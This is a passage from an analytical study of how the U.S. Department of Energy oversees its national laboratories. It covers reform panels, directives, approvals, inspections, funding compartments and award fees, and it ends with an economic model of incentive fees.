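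Some panel members had closer ties. Augustine was running Martin Marietta when it took over the Sandia contract in 1993, and he led its successor, Lockheed Martin, until 1997. Glauthier, the former deputy secretary of energy, sat on Lawrence Berkeley's advisory board while he co-chaired the commission. Neither man was an outsider, though these ties don't show that either man's judgment was wrong.

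DOE's funding is less of a concern for the critical reports. The department paid for the National Research Council's study, but any pressure from a sponsor would presumably have softened the criticism. The National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* disclosed that DOE also funded the tracking panel, so the concern applies more to the favorable verdict of 2020.

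The best evidence comes from panels with less reason to side with the contractors. Most members of the Galvin panel were new to the laboratories, and they reached the harshest verdict. The 2013 panel was responding to congressional staff who suspected that contractors were being paid for poor work, yet it still advised DOE to check fewer individual transactions. Together with the National Research Council's findings about how NNSA staffed its site offices, these conclusions make a good case that DOE was supervising many details it had hired contractors to manage. The panels offered much weaker evidence that this supervision harmed the research.

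### Why did so little change?

Glauthier and colleagues credited a series of panels around 2000 with improving how the laboratories certify nuclear weapons, and a 2003 commission with helping to prompt better evaluations at the Office of Science. But no panel produced the comprehensive change its members wanted.

Turnover among DOE's leaders helped end a plan much like one that Galvin's task force had recommended. In the 1990s, a secretary announced that outside regulators would take over safety regulation at the Office of Science laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration tested the idea at several laboratories, but new DOE leaders then dropped it, saying the transition would cost too much.

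DOE made another attempt at reform in response to a National Research Council study. Its three-year plan, called Mission First, covered governance, finance and contracting. A security breach at Y-12, a Tennessee weapons plant that is not one of the national laboratories, stalled the plan, and DOE canceled it in March 2013 after one year. By the 2015 commission's standard, the laboratories clearly suffered for another site's failure.

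Other proposals lapsed because nobody was responsible for carrying them out. Before Galvin's report, GAO had found that DOE responded to earlier advice by creating an office to coordinate the programs that used the laboratories, but gave it no authority to settle their disputes. Later, NNSA's laboratories identified DOE requirements that exceeded federal, state and local regulations and proposed revisions, but DOE acted on none of them. The 2015 commission therefore wanted a permanent body to follow up. NNSA has had something similar since 2016, when, according to the National Academies, the tracking panel began work. Relations improved over the next four years, but the panel gave much of the credit to NNSA's leaders, and the tracking's own contribution cannot be determined.

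DOE could not have made all the changes alone. Congress and the White House budget office control how finely the government divides the laboratories' money, and several outside agencies conduct inspections. The commission thought many members of Congress understood little about the laboratories. It also considered legislation an imprecise tool, and its main example was the creation of NNSA.

The panels also described habits that a reorganization would not remove. The National Research Council thought that mistrust could last for decades and that quick fixes would probably fail. In 2013, the National Academy of Public Administration warned that new directives and a few meetings would not change the behavior of officials who had spent their careers checking transactions. In 2020, contractor staff told the National Academies that they still expected to take the blame if anything went wrong,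 which gave them good reason to avoid risks.

The disagreement over remedies probably made reform harder. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the years after the Galvin report, described "a mountain of incompatible recommendations". An energy secretary who accepted the diagnosis could still choose among a nonprofit corporation, a set of memoranda and a reorganized NNSA, or could reject the boldest idea and promise to do better, as DOE did in 1995. Galvin's task force had predicted that fine-tuning would achieve little. But nobody tried its alternative of corporatizing the laboratories, so the later disappointments don't show that it would have worked.

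Nearly all of these explanations assume that the advice was sound and that something blocked it. DOE and Congress may also have kept some controls because they thought the risks justified them. The commission's own review of past reforms gives this some support, since it found that reforms worked best for simple, low-risk, non-nuclear operations and that nuclear or radioactive work was more complex and drew closer scrutiny.

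## How do rules, approvals and inspections displace management judgement?

The panels' complaints of micromanagement covered several different controls. DOE writes rules into laboratory contracts, reserves the right to approve particular actions, inspects the laboratories, asks for information, and divides budgets into compartments. Each control takes certain decisions away from the contractor, but the evidence of harm is much better for some than for others.

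### How a directive becomes binding

The headquarters office responsible for a subject, such as worker safety or personnel, drafts the DOE orders on it. The office usually attaches a contractor requirements document, which sets out what contractors must do. A review board of senior officials, on which the laboratories have one non-voting representative, examines the draft. Staff at headquarters, the site offices and the laboratories then comment on it through a web system, and the drafting office decides which comments reach the order's author. The deputy secretary gives final approval. The process takes about 150 days.

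At that point the order still binds no contractor. The contracting officer at each site office receives the attachment and asks the laboratory to work out what it would mean in practice. The two sides discuss whether to adopt it as written or adapt it, then amend the contract. From then on, a contractor that uses another method without DOE's agreement breaks its contract. The 2015 commission criticized this sequence in its technical volume, published by DOE, because laboratories typically assess a directive's effects only after DOE has approved it, when it is hard to change.

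A laboratory can ask DOE for an exemption from a rule or offer an equivalent standard. Sandia, for example, replaced DOE's quality assurance order with an international standard. But an exemption at one laboratory does not necessarily help others. Many laboratories met the international standard for environmental management, yet most of them had either never asked DOE to accept it in place of its own rule or had failed to get approval.

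In 2015, 87 of DOE's 129 orders contained requirements for contractors. The number of directives with such requirements rose from 1995, and faster in the 2000s, but after 2010 the number of orders leveled off and the number of manuals and notices fell. So by then the problem was mostly that existing requirements had built up. DOE is supposed to recertify each order every four years, and 60 of the 87 were overdue.

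DOE also publishes optional guides and technical standards that describe acceptable ways of meeting a requirement. Federal overseers and contractors tend to treat these as the preferred ways, so a laboratory that chooses a different method can expect to have to defend it.

The commission objected most to DOE's own rules for low-risk matters such as human resources and business services, where laws and professional standards already exist. A separate DOE rule means the laboratory must review, negotiate and document a second set of requirements. In the first half of 2015, NNSA proposed about 70 additions or changes to Sandia's contract. One would have replaced a human resources directive with two contract clauses. Sandia's staff spent about 150 hours reviewing it, and the contract stayed as it was. That is little work for a laboratory with a $2.5 billion budget, and it matters only because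 such reviews are so frequent. A single rule is a larger burden for a smaller laboratory. The Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, a physics laboratory in Virginia, estimated that documenting DOE's fire protection requirements would take a $75,000 consultant and two weeks of staff time, and it added a full-time employee to finish the work and maintain the program.

Some of the commission's examples are weaker. It cited a clause requiring vending machines to accept and dispense $1 coins as an example of DOE's excessive detail, but according to its own footnote, the clause comes from the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

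The commission's best example concerns outdated safety codes. In 2006, DOE issued a worker safety regulation that names particular editions of industry codes, including the 2005 National Electrical Code. New editions of that code came out in 2008, 2011 and 2014. Suppose a laboratory hired a local electrical firm in 2015 whose crew had trained on the latest edition and used it on every other job. Wiring a laboratory building to that edition would technically put the laboratory's contractor in violation of DOE's rule, while going back to the 2005 edition would lose a decade of safety improvements. The same regulation cites a 2004 code for boilers and pressure vessels, although manufacturers no longer make or certify vessels to that edition. Any sensible manager would use the current codes and risk enforcement. The commission did not say how often DOE had penalized anyone for this.

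Some people defended DOE's safety rules to the commission, saying that they reassured workers even where they differed from industry standards. Officials at Lawrence Berkeley said that the University of California, the lab's contractor, had chosen to apply some of DOE's construction safety requirements to its own campus buildings. The commission's recommendation 8 was therefore about how DOE writes rules. It asked the department to consult more of the people who know the work, and to match the level of control to the risk.

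### Many can refuse, one can agree

In its executive volume, also published by the Department of Energy (2015), the commission repeated a saying that almost anyone in the chain can refuse a request but only the top official can grant it. Even if each of six offices independently approves 90 percent of requests, only about 53 percent will get all six approvals. Real offices don't decide independently, and they probably delay requests more often than they refuse them, but each added approval still makes refusal or delay more likely.

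The commission also thought that each layer added its own margin of safety. In a hypothetical case, a DOE order lets a laboratory keep 100 liters of a solvent in one room. The site office, which would have to explain any violation, suggests 90. The laboratory's safety office sets an internal limit of 80 to stay safely below that, and the division tells its chemists to keep no more than 70. A chemist who needs 75 liters will blame DOE, although DOE's order allows that amount.

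Laboratories need approval to work for other agencies or private companies. Approval usually took two to four weeks, which the commission considered reasonable, but it sometimes took several months or even a year, and some customers gave up. Layers of review were only part of the reason. Some of the long delays came from disputes over intellectual property and requests to change standard contract terms, which a laboratory would have had to negotiate even with full authority to sign.

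The most detailed case is the 2012 restrictions on conference travel, which every laboratory complained about. After the White House budget office told all agencies to spend less on conferences, DOE required the deputy secretary's approval for any conference where the department's total travel costs would exceed $100,000, and a waiver from the secretary above $500,000. Because the thresholds applied to total costs, a physicist's trip to a large meeting could depend on how many people from other laboratories wanted to go. Approval could come so late that the laboratory paid more for registration, flights and hotels. Some scientists stopped submitting papers or accepting invitations to speak because they did not know whether they could attend.

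The attendance figures fit this account poorly. Argonne sent 1,969 employees to conferences in 2009 and 3,541 in 2014, and the number from Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, rose from 387 to 917. Attendance fell at three of the other four laboratories that supplied figures, most steeply at Savannah River, from 900 to 567. Research budgets changed over the same years, and the figures can't include trips that scientists never requested. The commission suggested that employees at some laboratories had learned to use the approval system to their advantage. The rules clearly took time and money, but the commission could not show that they reduced attendance overall.

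Confusion over who holds authority makes the layers worse. Until 2009, the contracting officer at Oak Ridge did not report to the manager of the site office, so the manager could support a project while the contracting officer held it up. Recommendation 10 would put everyone in a site office under its manager and define the office's role as supporting the mission. DOE's regional support centers supply specialists, such as real estate lawyers, whom no single site office needs full time, but some centers had also acquired their own approval authority. Recommendation 11 would return that authority to the site offices or headquarters.

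Recommendation 7 includes a general instruction to review and minimize approvals, but it does not list the ones to eliminate. The technical volume does propose moving approvals for outside work, conferences and foreign visitors to the site offices or, where appropriate, the laboratories.

### Inspections and audits

The commission defined external assessments as audits and inspections by bodies outside the laboratory, excluding scientific reviews by DOE's program offices and reviews by the contractor's parent organization. Most came from the local site office. Others came from DOE's inspector general, who looks for waste and fraud; its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which inspects safety and security; and bodies outside DOE such as GAO. In fiscal year 2014, the totals ranged from four at one laboratory to more than 300 at another. These are the figures for the three NNSA laboratories and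 for Brookhaven, an Office of Science laboratory on Long Island.

| Laboratory | External assessments | Internal assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | 324 | 172 |
| Sandia | 120 | 606 |
| Los Alamos | 116 | 495 |
| Brookhaven | 71 | 185 |

Livermore's site office carried out about 200 of the 324 inspections. It also made more than 1,000 walkthroughs a year, which the commission excluded because they were smaller than full inspections. Two years earlier, the laboratory had given the National Academy of Public Administration a breakdown of more than 1,100 site office assessments in fiscal year 2012, including 323 walkthroughs, 369 observations or surveillance, and 150 reviews of a functional area. Walkthroughs may have tripled after that, but more likely the commission used the word for several kinds of visit. By either count, federal inspectors were somewhere in the laboratory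 several times on an average working day. The commission did not know how many walkthroughs other laboratories had.

The number of inspections is a poor guide to how much they interfere. Brookhaven had far more local assessments than Office of Science laboratories of similar size, but its staff, who had a good relationship with the site office, did not find them burdensome. When the commission pressed the laboratories, only the three NNSA laboratories and Oak Ridge described assessments as a general burden, and Oak Ridge's complaint was about the inspector general. The commission concluded that assessments were not a crippling problem at most laboratories, a milder judgement than earlier panels had reached.

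The commission also suggested that a high ratio of internal to external assessments might indicate trust. By that measure, DOE would trust Sandia and Los Alamos more than Brookhaven, which contradicts nearly everything else the commission wrote about them. One reason for the contradiction is that laboratories do not choose all their internal assessments. Rules dictated about half of Sandia's and 44 percent of those that Los Alamos classified. Managers gain little discretion from carrying out inspections that DOE requires on a set schedule.

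An inspection can take up managers' time even when it finds nothing new. Idaho National Laboratory reported that a 2014 security inspection scheduled for three weeks ran from January 16 to April 17. The inspectors asked for 15,000 printed pages before arriving and for many of the same documents again on site. They ran two full-scale mock attacks, tested 350 employees, and held 150 briefings, meetings and interviews. The laboratory then had two hours to review 200 pages of findings. It put its costs at $1.3 million and said its own security program had already identified every problem. This is the laboratory's own account, and the inspection was one of many that followed the security breach at the Y-12 weapons plant. An outside check on a laboratory's security has some value even when it confirms what the laboratory reported, but requesting the same documents twice had no obvious purpose.

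Recommendation 12 was that inspectors should use work already done by the laboratory and the site office as much as possible, with suitable verification. In one case this happened by luck, when the inspector general's staff invited someone from Enterprise Assessments to a briefing, learned that his office had just examined the same subject, and dropped their plans.

### Requests for information

Even a data call, which only requires a laboratory to answer a question, takes staff away from other work on a timetable that somebody else sets. Officials often sent requests with short deadlines and did not explain how they would use the answers, so laboratory staff had to go back and ask. Some questions went to all 17 laboratories when one could have answered. One official asked laboratory staff for the emails, presumably the email addresses, of all 17 laboratory directors.

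Livermore, which had only recently begun tracking requests, logged more than 155 large ones in a year, not counting informal calls and quick questions. Most laboratories kept no extensive records, so it is unknown whether Livermore's total was typical.

The Office of Science had its deputy director for field operations screen requests to its ten laboratories and send those that passed to the right person at each. Both the office and the laboratories valued the screening. Some requests still bypassed him, especially those from elsewhere in DOE, and the commission gave no counts of requests from before and after. The National Academy of Public Administration had wanted each site office to do the screening, but a site office can't easily stop a question that headquarters has sent to every laboratory. Recommendation 13 therefore called for a single point of control, either for the whole department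 or for each program office.

### Moving money

Congress divides DOE's nuclear weapons appropriation into programs, projects and activities, which legally limit what the money can pay for. DOE's program offices then divide these lines into nine-digit reporting codes, and divide the codes by location.

| Part of DOE | Appropriations | Legal program lines | Reporting codes | Codes divided by place | By place, including earlier years' money |
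|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 70 | 321 | 1,278 | 2,369 |
| Office of Science | 3 | 26 | 253 | 1,054 | 2,120 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 3 | 18 | 84 | 553 | 1,253 |

One weapons appropriation was divided into 1,278 funding compartments, or 2,369 counting unspent money from earlier years. Congress created only the first 70, and DOE's program offices created the rest. No laboratory director has to deal with all of them, because they are spread across every site that does weapons work, including the production plants.

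The table omits another set of limits, which the commission called obligational control levels. These determine when DOE must go back to Congress. NNSA may move money between them without congressional approval only up to $5 million or just under 10 percent of the funding, whichever is lower.

Suppose the director of a weapons laboratory has $40 million this year for testing a component. In April, the director learns that the test equipment will be late and wants to spend $6 million on computer modeling instead. If both activities fall under the same congressional limit but have different reporting codes, the director sends a request to headquarters. The change does not formally need approval, but headquarters must verify that it is legal and enter it in DOE's accounts. If the activities fall under different congressional limits, the most NNSA can move on its own authority is just under $4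 million. To move the full $6 million, it must ask Congress, which takes three to six months, and NNSA usually holds such requests to send them together. The answer might arrive in October, after the fiscal year has ended. A prudent director would probably ask for less or leave the money where it is.

Federal project managers break the work under each reporting code into tasks, each with its own budget and milestones. The program to extend the life of the B61 nuclear bomb had one congressional control and four reporting codes in the commission's diagram, but just under 650 funding increments. At Oak Ridge, the National Academy of Public Administration found more than 2,500 projects sharing $2.5 billion of multiyear funding, and 40 percent of them were worth less than $50,000 each. A scientist there needed about ten projects to make up a full-time job.

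The number of compartments does not by itself show how tightly DOE controls a laboratory. The Office of Science had almost as many as the weapons program, but several laboratories said it built some flexibility into its projects. The commission found no sign that moving money between congressional limits was a problem outside the weapons program. Laboratories complained most about the energy efficiency office, which had the fewest compartments of the three but wrote the most rigid task plans. Staff at some laboratories said the whole issue did not affect them.

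DOE can reduce the number of funding compartments. By the time of the 2013 study, the Colorado field office of DOE's energy efficiency office had consolidated 237 compartments for solar research into eight and 176 for wind into nine. In recommendation 14, the commission asked all program offices to use larger compartments with fewer milestones and, where the law allowed, to let laboratories move money between compartments by notifying DOE.

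When Congress has not passed a budget on time, it funds agencies through a temporary law called a continuing resolution. During these periods, a provision of DOE's appropriations law applied legal control to funding at the level of smaller programs, projects and activities. In one example from DOE staff, this raised the number of legally controlled categories from 30 to more than 300. Recommendation 15 asked Congress to repeal the provision.

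### Letting the laboratory check itself

Since 2005, DOE has wanted contractor assurance systems to replace much of this inspection. Each laboratory measures and reviews its own performance, identifies its risks, and tracks whether it has fixed the problems it found. The contractor's parent organization oversees the system, and outside reviewers test it. The National Academy of Public Administration described the intended attitude of federal staff as "eyes on, hands off." Federal staff can see the same data as the laboratory's managers, and their job is to decide whether the system works and to inspect where it seems weak or the risks are high.

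Pacific Northwest had an unusually detailed method for ranking subjects for federal review. Its staff rated each hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplied the two. An injury to someone working alone scored 4 × 3 = 12 without precautions and 2 × 3 = 6 with the existing ones. The site office then averaged five ratings of its own, for such things as recent performance and the importance of the precautions. For lone working these were 1, 5, 2, 1 and 1, which average 2, so the final score was 6 × 2 = 12. Scores for the 44 subjects in worker safety ran from 0 to 41, and lone working ranked well below electrical safety and fire protection.

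Choosing inspections this way is more sensible than checking everything, but it has weaknesses. It starts from the laboratory's estimate of its own risks, so an overconfident laboratory would attract less attention. Averaging also hides warnings. In the example, the site office's confidence based on its own oversight was rated 5, the highest level of concern, but four low ratings canceled it out.

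Site offices that relied on these systems had less to do. After Argonne adopted one in 2010, its site office did fewer independent reviews and more often reviewed jointly with the laboratory or observed the laboratory's own reviews. Some site offices cut their staff by half. The commission attributed these cuts to capable managers, a repaired relationship with the laboratory, and a willingness to stop some activities. The offices at SLAC and Lawrence Berkeley shrank by leaving vacancies unfilled and dividing the duties among the remaining staff. The commission said that both still met all their federal responsibilities, though it did not describe any independent test of this.

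The NNSA field offices changed much less. Each had more than 80 staff, while Office of Science site offices had between 3 and 40. The NNSA offices had more rules to check and more dangerous work to oversee, and NNSA officials doubted that the laboratories' contractor assurance systems were mature enough to replace inspections. GAO found in 2015 that NNSA had no policy on how staff should use information from these systems to evaluate contractors, and might not have enough qualified people to do so. The commission thought that NNSA had misunderstood contractor assurance. NNSA treated it as a set of metrics for the laboratories to produce, and checking those metrics added a layer of oversight because NNSA didn't reduce its other oversight.

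NNSA's caution was only partly bureaucratic. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, doubted that self-monitoring could ever replace on-site inspection at the weapons laboratories. Staff at Sandia and Livermore told the National Academy of Public Administration that they did not intend to change the transactional approach at their own nuclear facilities. The failures of contractor assurance bear on whether these doubts were justified, and are part of the history of why oversight grew.

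Some inspectors do not rely on a laboratory's contractor assurance system even when it is good. Idaho was slow to adopt contractor assurance in 2013, but two years later the commission considered it a top performer, with a site office that trusted it. It still had the long security inspection of 2014, because the inspectors came from headquarters. Enterprise Assessments said it could not rely on site office assessments because the staff lacked the training to do critical security assessments. In recommendation 9, the commission asked local overseers to depend on the laboratories' systems as much as possible, with validation, and asked for peer reviews to bring the weaker systems up to standard. Only the more general wording of recommendation 12 covered inspectors from elsewhere.

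### The limits of recommendation 7

The commission's most important proposal on rules, Recommendation 7, asked DOE to give contractors more discretion "whenever possible." It would let laboratories use federal, state and national standards in place of DOE's own, but only for work that is non-nuclear, unclassified and does not involve high hazards. The commission thought it appropriate for DOE to have its own requirements for all other work.

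These conditions apply to individual activities, so a weapons laboratory could still benefit. Only 16 of Sandia's 1,239 buildings and other structures were nuclear or radiological, as were 136 of Los Alamos's 1,617. Both laboratories could in principle run a cafeteria or a payroll office under ordinary rules, but nuclear requirements tend to spread to neighboring work, and some laboratories were moving their nuclear operations together to prevent this. The classification condition probably excludes much more, since much weapons research is secret but not physically dangerous. The recommendation would therefore help a weapons laboratory with its administration and open science, but leave DOE's rules in place for much of its weapons work.

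Contractors would still have rules to follow under the recommendation. The electricians in the earlier example would work to a current code. The commission acknowledged that dropping DOE's administrative requirements might not change much about how contractors operate, because federal law and the contractors' own policies cover many of the same subjects. NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts, had used ordinary standards for more than a decade, apparently with success, but the National Academies reported in 2020 that NNSA had not adopted the approach anywhere else.

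### What does all this cost?

The commission could not determine how much time the laboratories spent on assessments, because very few recorded the hours and it could review figures from only three. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which DOE runs itself, had spent about 1,200 hours on four audits by the inspector general. Idaho's figure was for its security inspection. Livermore estimated that its internal assessments took about 345,000 hours and cost $32 million in one year.

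Livermore's figure is the most substantial of these, equal to about 2 percent of the laboratory's spending in fiscal year 2011, but it does not measure the burden of federal oversight. It covers the laboratory's inspections of itself. Rules required only about 40 percent of these, and any well-run organization would inspect itself to some extent. The figure leaves out the 324 external assessments, for which Livermore had only begun to record the effort. Livermore's estimate that an average contract modification took about 35 full-time-equivalent employees is hard to believe as stated. If that means 35 people working for a year, it is hundreds of times the effort that Sandia reported for reviewing its human resources clauses. It may instead be the number of people involved.

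Other bodies also did not fully measure the burden of DOE requirements. A DOE working group tried to measure the burden of assessments at the ten Office of Science laboratories and found the data incomplete. The National Academy of Public Administration put the cost-effectiveness of particular DOE safety rules outside the scope of its study. DOE itself did not comprehensively assess costs and trade-offs when it wrote new requirements. In 2020, the National Academies reported that some senior scientists at the NNSA laboratories spent up to 20 percent of their time on administrative tasks. The scientists were describing work that cheaper support staff could have done, and the laboratories had cut those staff to reduce overhead, so the figure does not measure time spent on compliance.

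A sound estimate would need records of the staff time that several laboratories spend on directives, approvals, data calls and inspections. It would also need an estimate of what each laboratory would spend under ordinary law and good management without DOE's requirements, since only the difference is a cost of DOE's control. The commission asked laboratories to consider tracking the effort they spend on assessments, which would supply some of those staff-time records. It also supported a proposal for DOE's own inspecting offices to publish an annual comparison of costs and benefits, although that would leave out GAO and all other inspectors from outside the department.

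## How does an award fee change what a laboratory works on?

DOE pays a laboratory contractor a fee on top of the costs it reimburses. The contractor uses the fee to cover expenses that the government won't reimburse, such as scholarships, local donations and part of some salaries, and keeps the rest. At most laboratories, some or all of the fee depends on a yearly federal rating. Glauthier and colleagues argued that these ratings encouraged box-checking, and in recommendation 6 they asked DOE to pay fixed fees instead. Economic theory partly supports their argument, but there is little direct evidence that award fees have changed the research the laboratories do.

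### Turning ratings into money

Livermore's contract sets the fee available each year. For fiscal year 2026, NNSA estimated that about $59.8 million would depend on the laboratory's rating. An evaluation plan divides this among six goals, with 40 percent for nuclear weapons work and 10 or 15 percent for each of the others. Each goal has broad objectives, such as fostering a "healthy, vibrant" research environment. Some goals also have key outcomes, which are specific tasks with deadlines. One required Livermore to complete 30-liter trials of an explosive formulation by June 30, 2026.

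After the year ends, the contractor assesses its own work, and NNSA considers that assessment alongside audits, inspections and project reviews. An "excellent" rating earns 91 to 100 percent of the award fee, "very good" 76 to 90, "good" 51 to 75, "satisfactory" at most 50, and "unsatisfactory" nothing. A contractor that only meets the contract's overall requirements for cost, schedule and technical performance is rated "satisfactory", and so loses at least half of its award fee. An NNSA official makes the final decision and does not need the contractor's agreement.

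Livermore's contractor could earn about $51.1 million in award fees in fiscal year 2025. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for the laboratory gives the percentage earned for each goal, so readers can calculate how much the contractor lost.

| Goal | Fee available | Share earned | Fee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $20.4 million | 93% | $1.43 million |
| Global nuclear security | $5.1 million | 95% | $0.26 million |
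| Science and technology | $5.1 million | 98% | $0.10 million |
| Operations | $7.7 million | 76% | $1.84 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $5.1 million | 90% | $0.51 million |
| Leadership | $7.7 million | 95% | $0.38 million |

The contractor lost more of its fee on operations than on nuclear weapons, although the weapons goal was worth more than twice as much. Better science could have earned it only another $100,000. To earn a larger fee the next year, it had most to gain from fixing its operations. That incentive may be reasonable. NNSA's complaints included slow answers to its questions about pay and benefits, but also unresolved security problems and more than 200 unreturned radiation badges, which could leave gaps in workers' exposure records.

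The Office of Science uses a different method, with the same structure at all ten of its laboratories. It grades each contractor on eight goals, using a scale from 0 to 4.3, where a B+ (3.1 to 3.4) means the contractor met expectations. Three goals cover science, one covers leadership, and four cover operations. The organizations that fund the research grade the science, and the Office of Science weights their grades by how much they spend at the laboratory. The site office grades operations.

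The Department of Energy's *FY 2024 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Lawrence Berkeley explains how these grades become a fee. The science score sets a percentage, which is 91 for a B+, 94 for an A- and 100 for an A+. The operations score sets a multiplier for that percentage, which is 100 percent for a B+ or higher, 95 percent for a B, and less for lower grades. Good operations can therefore prevent a reduction in the fee but cannot increase it. The leadership grade makes up a quarter of each score.

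The DOE Office of Science's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gave the laboratory an A- and two B+ grades for science, a B for leadership, and a B+, a B and two A- grades for operations. The example calculation below uses the middle of each grade's range and invented weights of 45, 30 and 25 percent for the science goals and 25 percent for each operations goal.

- Science: 0.75 × 3.41 + 0.25 × 2.90 = 3.28, which earns 91 percent.
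- Operations: 0.75 × 3.34 + 0.25 × 2.90 = 3.23, which gives a multiplier of 100 percent.

The contractor would earn 91 percent of its fee. Raising both of its Bs to B+ would bring no more money, because neither score would cross a threshold, but Livermore's contractor can gain from every extra point on operations. The Office of Science's method therefore gives a contractor less reason to keep improving paperwork that is already good enough.

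Both methods take staff time. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes a year-end round in which its divisions, its senior leaders, the University of California and DOE assess performance together. The laboratory also proposes some of the next year's specific targets, which DOE reviews and approves, so it has some influence over what DOE will grade.

### How large are the fees?

The commission found that the available fee in fiscal year 2014 averaged 1.76 percent of a laboratory's DOE budget. It called all of this money "award fee", but the appendix in the technical volume by Glauthier and colleagues shows that some of it was a base amount that did not depend on ratings.

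| Laboratory | Total available fee | Share of DOE budget | Award portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $63.4 million | 3.17% | $40.0 million |
| Livermore | $45.9 million | 3.83% | $27.6 million |
| Sandia | $28.1 million | 1.56% | $9.8 million |
| Argonne | $5.3 million | 0.88% | $5.3 million |
| Lawrence Berkeley | $4.5 million | 0.70% | $4.5 million |

The fee at risk at Livermore has more than doubled since then, from $27.6 million to $59.8 million, without adjusting for inflation. The laboratory's budget has presumably grown too, so the fee may not be a larger share of it. Office of Science fees are still small. According to WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026), Argonne's contractor earned $6 million for fiscal year 2025, or 94 percent of the available fee. Fermilab's contractor earned about $3.5 million, which was 91 percent of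 the available fee and roughly half a percent of the laboratory's budget.

Suppose one of Livermore's goals carries a hypothetical 20 percent of the fee, and NNSA scores it ten points lower than the year before. If the whole 2014 fee of $45.9 million were at risk, the contractor would lose $45.9 million × 0.20 × 0.10, or about $0.9 million. That is less than 0.1 percent of the laboratory's $1.2 billion budget. If only the award portion were at risk, the loss would be about $0.55 million.

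Even a loss as small as $0.9 million could influence a contractor that runs a billion-dollar laboratory. The contractor can't keep any of the budget, so it has more reason to compare the loss with its fee. The loss is 2 percent of the total fee. If unreimbursed expenses used up half the fee (another invented figure), the loss would be 4 percent of what the contractor kept.

The ratings also affect whether a contractor keeps its contract, which is worth far more than a higher fee in one year. The Office of Science considers them when it decides whether to extend a contract or open it to competition. Under Berkeley's plan, the contractor can qualify for extra years only if it scores at least 3.5 in science and 3.1 in operations, and it is disqualified by a B or lower on any science goal or a C+ or lower on any operations goal. *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne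 National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reported a five-year extension for Argonne's contractor from October 2026. At the 2025 rate, those five years would bring in about $30 million in fees, compared with about $0.2 million from raising one year's score from 91 to 94 percent.

DOE's use of yearly ratings to decide who keeps the contract is a problem for recommendation 6. If DOE paid a fixed fee but still used the ratings this way, contractors would have almost as much reason to worry about them as they do now. The Office of Science also publishes its grades, and a university might mind a public C more than losing a few hundred thousand dollars.

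### The argument for a fixed fee

Drawing on the Augustine–Mies panel, the commission argued that DOE needs items it can score before it can award a fee, and that the laboratory then works to satisfy those items while federal officials check them one by one. It also argued that a high fee makes the contractor look like a company pursuing profit instead of a partner, so officials trust it less.

Livermore's award fee depends only partly on scoreable items. Its 2026 plan contains only eight key outcomes, six for weapons work and two for construction, and none for the science goal. NNSA judges the rest of the contractor's performance against broad objectives, which leave plenty of room for opinion.

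The premise about box-checking has better support. In its 2025 evaluation of Livermore, which determined how much of $51 million the contractor would receive, NNSA noted that the laboratory had moved security officers' fitness records onto iPads, saving an estimated $10,000 a year. It also mentioned that Livermore had exceeded all six of its small-business targets and won an award from the employer-review website Glassdoor. A contractor that sees such achievements in its evaluation has good reason to seek more of them. However, NNSA did not put a value on individual items, so the iPads may have had no effect on the fee.

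Key outcomes also let NNSA change a laboratory's priorities during the year. In April 2026, NNSA and Livermore's contractor signed a revised plan with new outcomes for the second half of the fiscal year. NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for the Y-12 weapons plant even changed the percentage of the fee attached to two goals. This is the most direct way a fee can affect what a laboratory works on, although NNSA could also change the work through an ordinary work authorization.

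A fixed fee of $45.9 million would look as much like profit as an award fee of the same size, so the premise about profit concerns the size of the fee more than its form. The commission thought some recent NNSA fees were higher than they needed to be, but in recommendation 6 it called for fixed fees at "competitive rates" that reflected the contractor's risk and investment. For an industrial firm, a competitive rate might still be high.

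### When only some work can be measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a more general form of the box-checking problem, asking how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. A simplified version of their model shows the main result.

Suppose a laboratory's managers divide their effort between *x*, which DOE can measure, and *y*, which it can't. Closing safety findings on time might be *x*, and spotting a promising line of research might be *y*. The managers get satisfaction *m* from each unit of either kind of work, and a fee *b* for each unit of *x*. Effort becomes more tiring as they do more of it, and work on one task makes the other harder. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks interfere with each other. The managers choose *x* and *y* to maximize:

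*m*(*x* + *y*) + *bx* − (½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*)

The best choices for them are:

*x* = *m*/(1 + *k*) + *b*/(1 − *k*²)

*y* = *m*/(1 + *k*) − *kb*/(1 − *k*²)

Without a fee, the managers put the same effort into both tasks. A fee increases the measured work and reduces the unmeasured work by *k* times that increase. For example, if *m* is 6 and *k* is 0.5, they do 4 units of each task without a fee. With a fee of 1.5 per unit of measured work, they do 6 units of measured work and 3 of unmeasured work.

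Suppose an award fee leads a laboratory's managers to do two more units of measured work and one less unit of unmeasured work. They work harder overall, but if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of measured work, the government is worse off even before it pays the fee. It would then do better to pay a fixed amount and rely on the managers' own interest in the work.

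This fits the commission's view that incentive fees may suit some production operations but are not the best choice for research. A plant's output is easier to count than the value of a scientist's ideas. But laboratory award fees differ from the model in two ways that should reduce the harm. Federal officials can use their judgment to reward work that nobody can measure precisely. The fee also goes to the contractor, while scientists who don't receive it make many of the choices between tasks.

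### What happened when fees changed

The best chance to test the theory came in the 2000s, when NNSA put its contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore up for competition. The yearly fee at each laboratory had been less than $10 million under the University of California. NNSA told the National Research Council that it raised the fees to attract industrial bidders. They reached about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore, where 70 percent depended on performance. If the theory applied strongly, managers should have started to neglect research that the ratings did not measure. Typically, 10 percent or less of the performance fee was tied specifically to the quality of science and engineering.

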